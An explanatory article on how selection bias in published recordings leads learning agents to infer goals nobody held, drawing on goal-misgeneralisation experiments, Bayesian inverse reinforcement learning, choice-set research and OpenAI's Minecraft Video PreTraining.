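# Selection bias in online demonstrations and the goals agents infer from them

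## How agents learn goals from recordings, and how recordings get selected

Selection bias in online demonstrations is the gap between what people ordinarily do and what their published recordings show them doing. Artificial agents in games, cars and robots increasingly learn how to act from recordings of people, and some also learn from them what counts as acting well. A demonstration is any recording of behaviour from which an agent learns, even if the person in it did not mean to teach anyone. When the recordings show too many highlights and accidents and too little routine behaviour, an agent that treats them as typical can learn goals that nobody in them held.

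A thousand players might finish a level of a platform game by running along the floor, climbing the stairs and leaving through the door at the top, and none of them would think the run worth keeping. Another player might misjudge a jump, bounce off an enemy's head and land on the doorstep from half a level away, and that run goes online. An agent learning from online recordings would then see a player who apparently crosses levels by jumping on enemies. It would never see the other thousand runs, which are ordinary competent behaviour, meaning what capable people routinely do when nothing remarkable happens.

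### From recording to goal

Agents can learn goals from recordings in several ways. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. In a video game, for example, a network receives a frame and outputs a probability for every possible button press, and training raises the probability of the button the player pressed. No one specifies a goal, but an agent that has learned the button presses for bouncing off enemies will act as if it wanted to bounce off them.

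Inverse reinforcement learning represents the goal explicitly, as a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. The classical version assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Later versions relax this assumption by treating the demonstrator's choices as partly random (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). In a popular form, the probability of a whole run τ, given a reward function R, is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so a person with that goal should produce higher-scoring runs more often. The learner then looks for the R that makes the recorded runs likely. Because it infers reward from frequency, it will overestimate the reward for any kind of run that appears too often in the recordings.

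Even an unbiased sample may leave the reward undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) borrow the term "experimental unidentifiability" from earlier literature to describe behaviour that is optimal under two different rewards. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour only in situations the observer never saw. Selection can make this worse by removing situations that would distinguish the rewards.

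A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, and engineers can use its scores to train or steer another agent. It might learn from rated clips, or from successful clips on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion. The model can give high scores to anything the well-scored clips have in common, including features irrelevant to the task.

The remaining method is hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever a recording later shows as the goal of the behaviour before it. A program takes a later frame, say thirty seconds on, and trains the agent to predict the player's actions given that frame as the target. Because the goals come from the recordings themselves, large amounts of unlabelled video become usable. However, the method can't distinguish outcomes the player intended from accidents, so if a player lands on a doorstep after a lucky bounce off an enemy's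 head, the data treats the bounce as a deliberate way of getting there.

### Six points at which behaviour drops out

The selection function, s(behaviour), is the probability that a given piece of behaviour ends up in the training data. Behaviour must pass through six stages to reach an agent, and it can drop out at any of them: a player does it, records it and publishes the recording, a platform ranks the recording, a scraper finds it by keyword, and researchers filter what was scraped. Mild preferences at these stages multiply. If each of the five stages after the first favoured bouncing over climbing the stairs by two to one, a bounce would be thirty-two times as likely as a climb to reach the agent.

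Some situations are missing before recording even starts, because skilled people stay out of trouble. They rarely end up at the bottom of a pit, for example, so their recordings rarely show the climb out that a novice would need to make. Recordings also overrepresent planned attempts, since a player is more likely to press "record" before trying something than before an idle evening, and they overrepresent people who own the equipment. Some people will also perform for the recording. These are inferences from common experience rather than measurements.

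A random sample of YouTube complicates the expectation that the skew towards spectacle is worst at the publishing stage. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew the sample for *Dialing for Videos* by guessing video identifiers. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that each hit took more than a billion guesses, and that a university computing cluster needed months to find about 10,000 videos. The team watched a subsample and coded it by hand. Nearly 30% of it was about video games, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), and many of those videos showed friends playing together with their microphones on. The sample also included classified advertisements, condominium board meetings and homework assignments. So little of it was professional that the coders' questions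 about editing and monetisation were mostly irrelevant.

People publish many dull videos, which weakens the simple claim that the internet holds only highlights. Publishing could still be selective, because a random sample of uploads excludes play that nobody uploaded, and the reported categories sort videos by subject, not by whether the play was typical.

Publishers of robot videos have more obvious reasons to be selective. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, points out that the public sees robots mainly through curated demonstration videos. In a survey experiment with 9,341 people in six countries, viewers who saw no disclosure correctly judged whether a person was operating the robot remotely only 52.4% of the time, and identified the range of tasks it could do only 27.9% of the time. The experiment varied what viewers learned about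 remote operation and computer-generated footage. It did not vary how many failures they saw, and its subjects were people, so it supports the worry about agents only by analogy.

Ranking makes the videos people see measurably less typical of what is uploaded. Zuckerman and McGrady report that the median YouTube video has 41 views and that only 4% of videos have more than 10,000. In the 2023 sample, sixteen videos received more than half of all views. Recommendations drive almost three-quarters of the site's traffic, and Zuckerman (2023) notes in *How big is YouTube?* that the site tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. Google lists viewers' watch history and comparisons between people with similar habits among the main signals behind those recommendations. Selection at this stage therefore favours whatever strangers click on. A recorded board meeting can serve its purpose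 with ten views, and a recording of someone climbing the stairs may stay online for years without being found by any viewer or any program that follows recommendations.

Training data gathered through the search box inherits this ranking. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) warns that keyword samples systematically over-represent popular and algorithmically amplified videos, and that a search engine may return only results above some threshold of popularity. A batch of search results with only 1,000 to 10,000 views each still comes entirely from the top tenth of the site. Keyword searches also favor things that people thought to name. A player who uploads the bounce will put it in the title, but the stairs have no name to search for. English keywords also miss most of the site, since only about 28% of videos are in English.

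Researchers make the final selection. They may drop clips that are short, shaky or off-topic, and sometimes those in which the person fails. Keeping or discarding a recording because of how it ended is called outcome selection, and the data left after removing failures and poor attempts is called success-only data. Similar filtering happened at a state-owned photo developer in communist Hungary that Zuckerman and McGrady describe. Customers could tick a box on the order form asking for "only the good ones", and the machine operators threw away the faulty prints before those customers saw them. Scholars later rescued many of these prints from the bins, and they now form part of an unusually full record of daily life in the country.

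### Goal, skill or belief

Suppose an agent trained on the uploads reaches the level with the stairs and throws itself at the enemy. An observer can't tell from the leap alone what went wrong. The agent may have been heading for the stairs and mistimed a jump, in which case it lacks skill. It may instead have been heading for the door and expected the bounce to carry it there, because every bounce in its data had ended on the doorstep. In that case, the error is a wrong belief about consequences in the agent's world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after a given action. The goal is clearly at fault only if the agent could climb the stairs, predicted that the bounce would probably fail, and bounced anyway.

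The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides faults in goals by their origin. "Goal misspecification" means a developer or user supplied an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted, and "goal misgeneralisation" means the model drew the wrong general lesson from its training data. Both leave the agent with a misspecified goal in the broad sense, meaning an objective, explicit or implied by its choices, that differs from the one people intended. Skewed recordings can cause either fault, depending on whether someone first turns them into a reward.

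A usable test for a wrongly learned goal has to rule out lack of skill and false belief. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, and counts it as capable if a little extra tuning would let it do the task well. If it is not capable, the failure is one of skill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) helps separate false beliefs from wrong goals by distinguishing the environment's true causal structure, the agent's subjective model of it, and the utility the agent pursues. Together, the papers suggest asking whether the agent competently pursues the wrong goal when the right one is equally available. "Available" has to cover what the agent knows as well as what it can reach, so an agent that sincerely predicts success for the bounce has not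 rejected the door.

In practice, errors in an agent's goals and errors in its expectations overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that propose their own targets and then estimate which ones they can reach. These estimates depend on the agent's knowledge of its own abilities, so false beliefs about what is feasible can lead it to misjudge targets and accept bad ones. An agent that only clones behaviour makes no explicit predictions to inspect, so there may be no sharp line between a wrong goal and a wrong expectation.

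An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether an agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. They placed a language-model agent in small grid mazes where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The model may have learned this habit from text about games in which keys are worth having, but the researchers did not trace its source. Since the agent nearly always reached the goal, the habit is at most a slight goal error, and it might equally reflect a leftover belief that keys are needed.

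### CoinRun and what followed

The standard illustration uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling game with procedurally generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still ran capably to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right.

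In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so nearly all of the agent's coins were collected by accident. In their own method, an agent explored the new levels without reward, formed two candidate rewards from what it saw, and showed a person one picture for each. After the person chose once between the two and the agent trained further on the new levels, it collected the coin 71.70% of the time.

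By the test above, this looks like a goal error, though the agent might instead have falsely believed that the reward was at the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, did rate the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was in view. But when they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, passing the spot the critic valued most. If the agent had been acting on the critic's mistaken estimate of where the reward was, it would have stopped at the wall.

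CoinRun involved no human recordings, so it applies to them by analogy. Like a selection function, the coin's fixed position removes the cases that would distinguish the intended goal from its rival. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. But in a maze game from the same study, in which a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

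Later work has generalised the observation. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the same behaviour is best for two goals throughout training, but the goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a method that does distinguish between them. In its grid worlds, randomly varying the training levels still produced the failure. Training that concentrates on regret, the shortfall between what the agent achieves in a level and the best it could have achieved, was more robust but did not eliminate the failure.

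Misdirected agents are also fairly consistent in what they prefer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. Using a single score per object, they could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target. If the same holds for agents that imitate recordings first and train on rewards afterwards, the later training may not erase what the agents learned from the recordings. However, Brown and Young used rewards in both stages and tested agents only in toy mazes.

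The experiment closest to learning from demonstrations comes from Shah and colleagues. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, alongside a partner that always visited them correctly, and it learned to copy the partner's path. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. The partner had never made a mistake during training, so following it had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order.

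## Why ignoring selection leads to the wrong goal

The agent that followed a bad partner into penalties had only seen cases where following a partner also scored points. A learner that watches published recordings may see many cases that distinguish two goals and still infer the wrong one, because selection for publication distorts the proportions of those cases. Bayes' rule gives the size of this error if the learner's designer can specify how people act on their goals and which behaviour they publish.

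### Inferring a goal from noisy behaviour

A Bayesian learner starts with several candidate goals and a degree of belief in each. When it sees a run, it works out how probable that run would be under each goal and multiplies its beliefs accordingly. The probabilities usually come from the exponential rule familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, known as Boltzmann rationality, with a parameter β added:

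P(behaviour | goal) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what serves their goal. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this model as the standard one for human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and notes that most methods treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy people's choices are overall.

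Suppose a platform game has a glitch that lets a skilled player skip most of a level. Some players want to complete the level, and others want to finish it as fast as possible. The glitch is hard to pull off, so in this invented example, players who want completion use it in 2% of their runs, and players who want speed use it in 60%. With β set to 1, the completion goal makes an ordinary run worth about 3.9 units more than a glitch run, because exp(3.9) is about 49, the ratio of 98% to 2%. The speed goal makes a glitch run worth 0.4 units more than an ordinary one.

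### Adding the selection function

When an agent sees only published runs, the selection function enters the model like this:

P(behaviour | goal, published) = s(behaviour) × P(behaviour | goal) / Z(goal)

Z(goal) is the sum of s(behaviour) × P(behaviour | goal) over everything people might do. It is the share of all play that would get published if people had that goal. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

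Of the two new terms, only Z affects how a learner compares goals. A given video has the same s whatever its player wanted, so s cancels, but Z remains because different goals lead people to produce different amounts of publishable play. Astronomers face the same problem, since their instruments detect the brightest and loudest sources most easily. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, say that the most common mistake is to include the detection probability only as a multiplier on each observed event. That multiplier has no effect for an event already in the catalogue, and the correction belongs in the normalising factor.

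The bias also appears in the inferred reward. Multiplying exp(β × reward) by s gives the same result as adding (ln s)/β to the reward. A learner that ignores selection and can fit any reward will therefore recover the players' true reward plus a bonus for whatever people like to publish.

### Ten videos of a level

Suppose everyone wants completion. People publish fast runs with probability 0.5 and ordinary runs with probability 0.005. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are fast and 980 are ordinary, so about 10 fast runs and 5 ordinary ones go online. Fast runs make up 2% of play but 67% of the videos. The ordinary run's reward is 3.9 units higher, but because people are 100 times as likely to publish a fast run, selection adds ln 100, or 4.6 units, to the fast run's apparent reward and makes it seem 0.7 units higher.

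A naive learner, which treats the videos as typical play, watches ten of them, seven of which are fast. It starts with even odds between the two goals. Each fast video multiplies the odds that players want speed by 0.60/0.02, or 30, and each ordinary video multiplies them by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. After all ten videos, the odds are about 1.5 billion to 1 that players want speed.

A learner that knows s draws a different conclusion from the same ten videos. If players wanted speed, it would expect people to publish 30.2% of all play and 99.3% of the videos to be fast. If players wanted completion, it would expect those figures to be 1.49% and 67%. A fast video is weak evidence, favouring speed by 1.48 to 1, because most videos would be fast under either goal. An ordinary video favours completion by about 50 to 1, because very few videos would be ordinary if players wanted speed. The three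 ordinary videos outweigh the seven fast ones, so the learner favours completion by about 7,900 to 1.

The two learners differ by a factor of about 12 trillion, entirely because of Z. This factor is the ratio 0.302/0.0149 raised to the tenth power, because there are ten videos.

### Why more videos make the learner surer

In this example, each additional video multiplies the naive learner's odds for speed by about 7.3 on average. After a hundred videos, those odds would be roughly 10^86 to 1, even though no player has speed as a goal.

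Bayesian learners generally behave this way when the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, belief concentrates on the available hypothesis closest to the distribution that produced the data. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. The naive learner considers only two hypotheses about the videos, that 60% of the runs are fast or that 2% are. The actual figure of 67% is about 0.01 from the first and 2.0 from the second, so the learner concludes that the goal is speed.

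Survey researchers know a version of this as the big data paradox. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) found that an estimate of support for Donald Trump from 2.3 million survey responses had the same mean squared error as one from a simple random sample of about 400, because willingness to respond was very slightly correlated with voting preference. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) explains that if this correlation and the sampled fraction of the population stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, so the confidence interval shrinks around an estimate that stays wrong. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), the two largest of three surveys had narrower margins of error but more bias than a small traditional poll.

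These surveys estimated proportions, which a goal learner also depends on. Checking how well its favoured goal fits the data would do little to reveal the learner's mistake, because the speed goal predicts 60% fast runs and the learner observes 67%, a small gap. If the learner can also adjust β, raising it by about three-quarters makes the speed goal predict 67% exactly. The learner would then conclude that players want speed and pursue it a bit more consistently than it had assumed. No single value of β shared by both goals would make completion fit better than speed.

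### Why published videos can't reveal both the goal and the selection

The learner that knew s got the right answer, but a learner can't estimate both s and the goal from the videos. The odds of a fast run among the videos equal the odds of a fast run in play multiplied by the publishing ratio. If the goal is completion and the ratio is 100 to 1, the odds among the videos are 100 × 2/98, or 2.04. If the goal is speed and the ratio is 1.36 to 1, they are 1.36 × 60/40, which is also 2.04. In both cases 67% of the videos show fast runs, and more videos won't help the learner tell the two apart. The same is true of any two goals under which players do both kinds of run at least occasionally, because some publishing ratio will always make the odds equal.

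Knowing how much people played helps only if s is known as well. Mandel and colleagues show how to use the number of detections as evidence when a model predicts it. With the publishing probabilities from the example, 1,000 runs should yield about 15 videos if players want completion and about 302 if they want speed, which settles the matter at once. But if s is unknown, speed-seekers who publish 1.7% of their fast runs and 1.2% of their ordinary ones would also produce ten fast videos and five ordinary ones. The learner needs evidence from outside the published set, such as a sample of runs that nobody uploaded. (With a trustworthy s, it could reweight the videos instead.)

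A more general impossibility result underlies this one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) examines whether a preference for simple explanations can separate what people want from how they fall short of it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the result as showing that it is generally impossible to infer both a demonstrator's reward and the model linking that reward to behaviour, so a method has to assume the model or learn it from other data. Selection adds another unknown to the link between reward and behaviour.

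A preference for mild selection would be particularly unhelpful in the speedrun example. A learner that assumed the smallest publishing bias consistent with the videos would infer that the goal is speed, which requires a ratio of only 1.36, rather than completion, which requires a ratio of 100. Someone who knows how people use video sites might find a ratio of 100 believable, but that knowledge comes from outside the videos.

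*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case with the same structure. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the records leave out blood pressure. Someone applying standard inverse reinforcement learning to these records might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The records are equally consistent with the doctors having been right every time for a reason that wasn't recorded. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the completeness of the records or the doctors' judgment.

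Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information must be missing for their decisions to look near-optimal. Their algorithm fits the best ordinary reward, holds it fixed, and then adds the smallest adjustments to individual episodes that would explain the remaining choices. In synthetic tests, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. The method estimates how much information is missing but doesn't recover it. It also deals with missing facts about recorded episodes, whereas publication removes whole episodes, so its results apply to online video only by analogy.

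Watching people in more than one environment resolves a different ambiguity, which can remain even in an unbiased sample. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. That assumes the learner sees what the experts really do. If people favour glitch videos equally strongly on two levels, the publishing bonus will look like a constant fondness for glitches, and the learner will assume the same fondness on a third level.

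*Supervised Reward Inference* cites a result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always yields a wrong reward, though that reward might still be close to the right one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that an adversary can design small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. A publishing ratio of 100 to 1 is not a small error, so the reward could be badly wrong even under those conditions.

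### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

A learner also has to assume something about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses the term "choice set" for the options a person chooses from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

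Under the Boltzmann model, limiting the choice set is equivalent to applying the selection formula with s equal to 1 for options in the set and 0 for all others. Choosing noisily among three runs gives the same distribution as choosing noisily among a hundred that include those three, then deleting any choice outside them. The work on choice sets is therefore relevant when some kinds of behaviour are never published. The experiments fit this model less closely because their simulated people always picked the best option they had.

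Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments on four 20-by-20 grids, with lava of varying intensity and a goal in one corner. The true reward combined the lava crossed, reaching the goal, and a penalty for each time step. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her choice set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. The researchers then measured regret, the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real choice set, so negative regret means the mistaken assumption helped. They repeated this for 24 randomly drawn pairs of choice sets in each of five classes of error, defined by how the two sets overlapped and whether the best demonstration in either set was available to the person.

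| Robot's assumed choice set, compared with the person's | Was the best demonstration available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake often left its route no worse. When the best demonstration was available to the person, assuming too small a set made the robot overconfident, and assuming too large a set had exactly the opposite effect, making it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

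The high-regret errors occurred when the person could not give the best demonstration and the robot's set also left out some of her real options. Regret reached 24.7 in one such case. For example, the person might have two bad routes and take the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains that route but not the worse one, and every other route in it is shorter and crosses less lava. Because she appears to have picked the worst available option, the robot infers that she wants long routes and lava.

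In a fifth grid, the choice sets were based on a plausible human habit instead of being random. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "the end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. When the person gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the lava-free route. Its beliefs became less certain than they should have been (the entropy change was −0.614). Its regret was 0.666, almost three times the average for random sets that were too large and contained a better demonstration than the person could give.

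Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. This is sensible for avoiding those errors, but the robot in the fifth grid already assumed the larger set. An agent that assumes anyone might have published any run is in a similar position. The assumption may be harmless if the best behaviour gets published. But if the best behaviour is climbing the stairs and nobody uploads it, the agent will treat its absence as a sign that players dislike stairs. The experiments show this for simulated people in small grids, but don't measure how often it happens with real video.

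### Demonstrations meant to teach

People who make tutorials change their behaviour for the viewer's benefit, so demonstrators are already selecting what to show before they upload anything. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross grids of coloured tiles and analysed data from 58 of those people. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points. Some participants just played for points. Others also knew that another person would watch them and apply what they had learned to a new grid. These teachers took detours through every safe colour and looped back over tiles they had already crossed. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group, though both groups earned the same number of points.

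The model of teaching in *Showing versus Doing* starts from an observer who reads behaviour literally, as an attempt to earn reward. The teacher then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to the true reward:

P(demonstration | reward, teaching) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

The exponent α measures how hard the teacher tries to make the goal clear. When α is 1 and the observer starts by treating all rewards as equally likely, the model reduces to the selection formula. The probability of a demonstration under ordinary behaviour is multiplied by s, which is largest for demonstrations that few other goals would produce. Tutorials are then selected, like highlights, but for being distinctive rather than spectacular.

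A learner that treats a teacher's demonstration as ordinary behavior can misinterpret the parts meant to teach. If a teacher loops three times over orange tiles, the learner may infer that orange tiles are rewarding. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered rewards better from teachers than from ordinary players, but they had allowed it to assign a positive reward only to the goal, so it could not have inferred that the tiles were rewarding.

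Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, model an earlier experiment in which an adult tidying a table placed a magnetic block on some paperclips. Four-year-olds explored the block's magnetism more when the adult first said "Look, watch this" than when the adult placed it on purpose but without comment. An agent that assumed the adult was only tidying would treat the placement as noise, because it does nothing to tidy the table. In one of their experiments, players who knew that an observer was learning from them made risky jumps near penalty tiles more often, partly to show that they expected the jumps to work. An agent trained to imitate recordings of these players would copy the risky jumps without learning why the players made them.

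*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that it is more dangerous for a learner to wrongly assume its demonstrators are teaching than to wrongly assume they are not. Suppose a robot wants to know whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a person who is just going somewhere uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees someone on the pavement and assumes they are just going somewhere, its odds that the grass is forbidden rise from even to 2 to 1. That is too weak if the person was teaching, because a teacher would take the pavement only if the grass were forbidden. A robot that assumes teaching will be certain the grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong whenever the person was allowed on the grass and just happened to take the pavement.

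Their proof that the second error is worse takes two steps, both true by definition. A teacher's demonstrations help a literal learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour does, and a literal learner responds to ordinary behaviour at least as well as any other learner could. So in any task where both parties share the same payoff, a literal learner with a teacher does at least as well as a teaching-minded learner with someone who isn't teaching.

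Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile recordings. The literal learner inferred the reward more accurately even when people were trying to teach, although its lead in that condition was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people teach inconsistently. The model of ordinary behaviour fitted 89.7% of the ordinary players better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When they simulated teachers with that degree of inconsistency, the teaching-minded learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, too little to explain its full disadvantage.

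Human observers also gained more from good demonstrations than from knowing the demonstrator's intentions. In *Communication in Action*, watching teachers rather than ordinary players multiplied the odds of judging a tile correctly by 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied them by 1.14.

Literal reading is thus a reasonable default for a learner that can't tell tutorials from ordinary play, but it doesn't protect the learner from selective publishing. The proof depends on a demonstrator whose choices improve the learner's inference, and people who upload glitches to impress their friends aren't trying to do that. The naive learner in the speedrun example reads every video literally and is wrong by a factor of trillions.

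### When selection does no harm

Ignoring selection doesn't affect the comparison between goals when Z is the same for all of them. This happens if people publish everything at the same rate, however low. For example, if they uploaded 0.5% of fast runs and 0.5% of ordinary ones, the uploads would be as reliable as a random sample of the same size. It also happens if people decide what to publish for reasons unrelated to how the goals differ, such as whether their microphone was working.

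Under moderate selection, the naive learner can still infer the right goal, but with the wrong degree of confidence. In the speedrun example, the learner will eventually conclude that the goal is completion as long as fast runs make up less than about 21% of the videos. If 2% of actual play is fast, fast runs can be up to about 13 times as likely to be published as other runs before the learner infers the wrong goal. The margin is this wide only because the two goals predict such different behaviour.

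Behaviour cloning can still work when recordings over-represent some situations, provided that what people did in those situations does not affect which recordings are published. If a channel uploads every attempt at an ice level and nothing else, its videos accurately show how its players move on ice, but not how they move anywhere else. If the channel starts deleting the dull attempts, the videos no longer accurately show how its players move on ice either.

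Selection can even help if it favours the outcome people intended. If the probability of publication rises exponentially with the true reward, selection adds a bonus proportional to that reward, and the learner infers the right goal but overestimates how consistently people pursue it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a related result for agents that copy only successful attempts. Filtering reweights each action in proportion to how often it leads to success, so an exact copy of the filtered behaviour succeeds at least as often as the original. The gain may be tiny, though. In one of Russo's examples, a player chooses equally often between two slot-machine arms that pay off 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Copying only the winning pulls raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always pulling the better arm would raise it to 50.5%.

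The guarantee depends on filtering by the outcome that matters. Russo warns that filtering by a proxy, such as a score above some threshold, can strengthen the effect while moving the agent away from the true objective. Keeping the runs in which a player reached the door would favour play that reaches doors, but keeping those that beat a record time would favour the glitch, even if most attempts at it end in a pit. Some successful runs also depend on luck, which an agent can fail to recreate when it copies the actions, so it may overestimate how often it will succeed even if it chooses well.

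## Minecraft videos

A filter that uses the wrong score can push an agent towards the wrong goal, and Minecraft has no score. Players are free to mine, farm, fight or build in a randomly generated world of blocks. A learner has to work out their goals mostly by watching them, and players have uploaded hundreds of thousands of hours of video. OpenAI used such videos to train an agent that copies players. The creators of MineDojo, a research platform, used them to build a reward model, and the robotics company Pantograph used them to train an agent that tries to reach the scene shown in a picture.

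### OpenAI's Video PreTraining

Behaviour cloning needs to know which keys the player pressed, but a Minecraft video shows only what happened on screen. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. Seeing later frames makes this much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player must have pressed the inventory key. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings held back from training. The researchers used it to label online videos, then trained a larger network on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning.

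The team found the videos with 29 search queries, such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft gameplay no webcam". Most queries were for beginners' guides or the start of a new game. The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned timelapses, animations, multiplayer games or consoles, which left about 270,000 hours. They then kept only survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather or craft everything, and cut segments where a logo or the player's face covered part of the screen. Paid workers sorted 8,800 frames to train a classifier for this step, which reduced the collection to about 70,000 hours.

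The filter improved the agent considerably. With equal computing budgets, a small model trained on 2,094 hours of clean early-game footage made about ten times as many crafting tables (the workbench needed to make most later tools) as one trained on 14,785 unfiltered hours. None of these steps selected recordings by how they ended. They probably made the data more ordinary by removing creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks and build many of the game's most impressive structures. But they also skewed the data towards the first minutes of a new game, and search rankings still affected which beginners' videos the team found.

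The researchers also removed idle actions. Players press nothing and leave the mouse still in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game to finish or are away from the keyboard. Early cloned models often did nothing in over 95% of frames. An observer might have concluded that these agents wanted to stand still, although the players they copied did not. Deleting the idle frames generally increased crafting, but it also set the selection function to zero for waiting, which is ordinary competent behaviour. The team later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better, but by then it had already trained its largest models.

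One version of the agent kept idling even though its training data contained no idle frames. It chose each key independently, so it could easily end up pressing none. Making the network choose combinations of keys together reduced the problem. The idling came from how the network represented actions, so anyone who inferred a goal from it would have been wrong about both the players and the data.

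### What the copied agent did without a goal

The finished model took only recent frames as input, so nobody could give it a specific task. Baker and colleagues let it play 2,500 survival games of an hour each. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and occasionally built a crafting table. It also made dyes from flowers it picked, ate berries, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, swam, and took items from village chests. This is unremarkable behaviour for an agent trained on uploaded videos, and it looks more like a beginner's play than a highlight reel. However, the model made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44.

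That gap could come from a lack of skill or from different habits, and two further rounds of training help distinguish between these explanations. In one round, the researchers used about 3,000 hours of online clips that began in the first five minutes of a video and whose descriptions suggested a new game. Training on these clips increased the number of crafting tables 2.5 times but produced no new behaviour. In the other, they used about 420 hours of recordings of contractors who had been asked to build a basic house in ten minutes. After training on those, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make wooden and stone tools. A model trained on the house recordings without first learning from online video did far worse.

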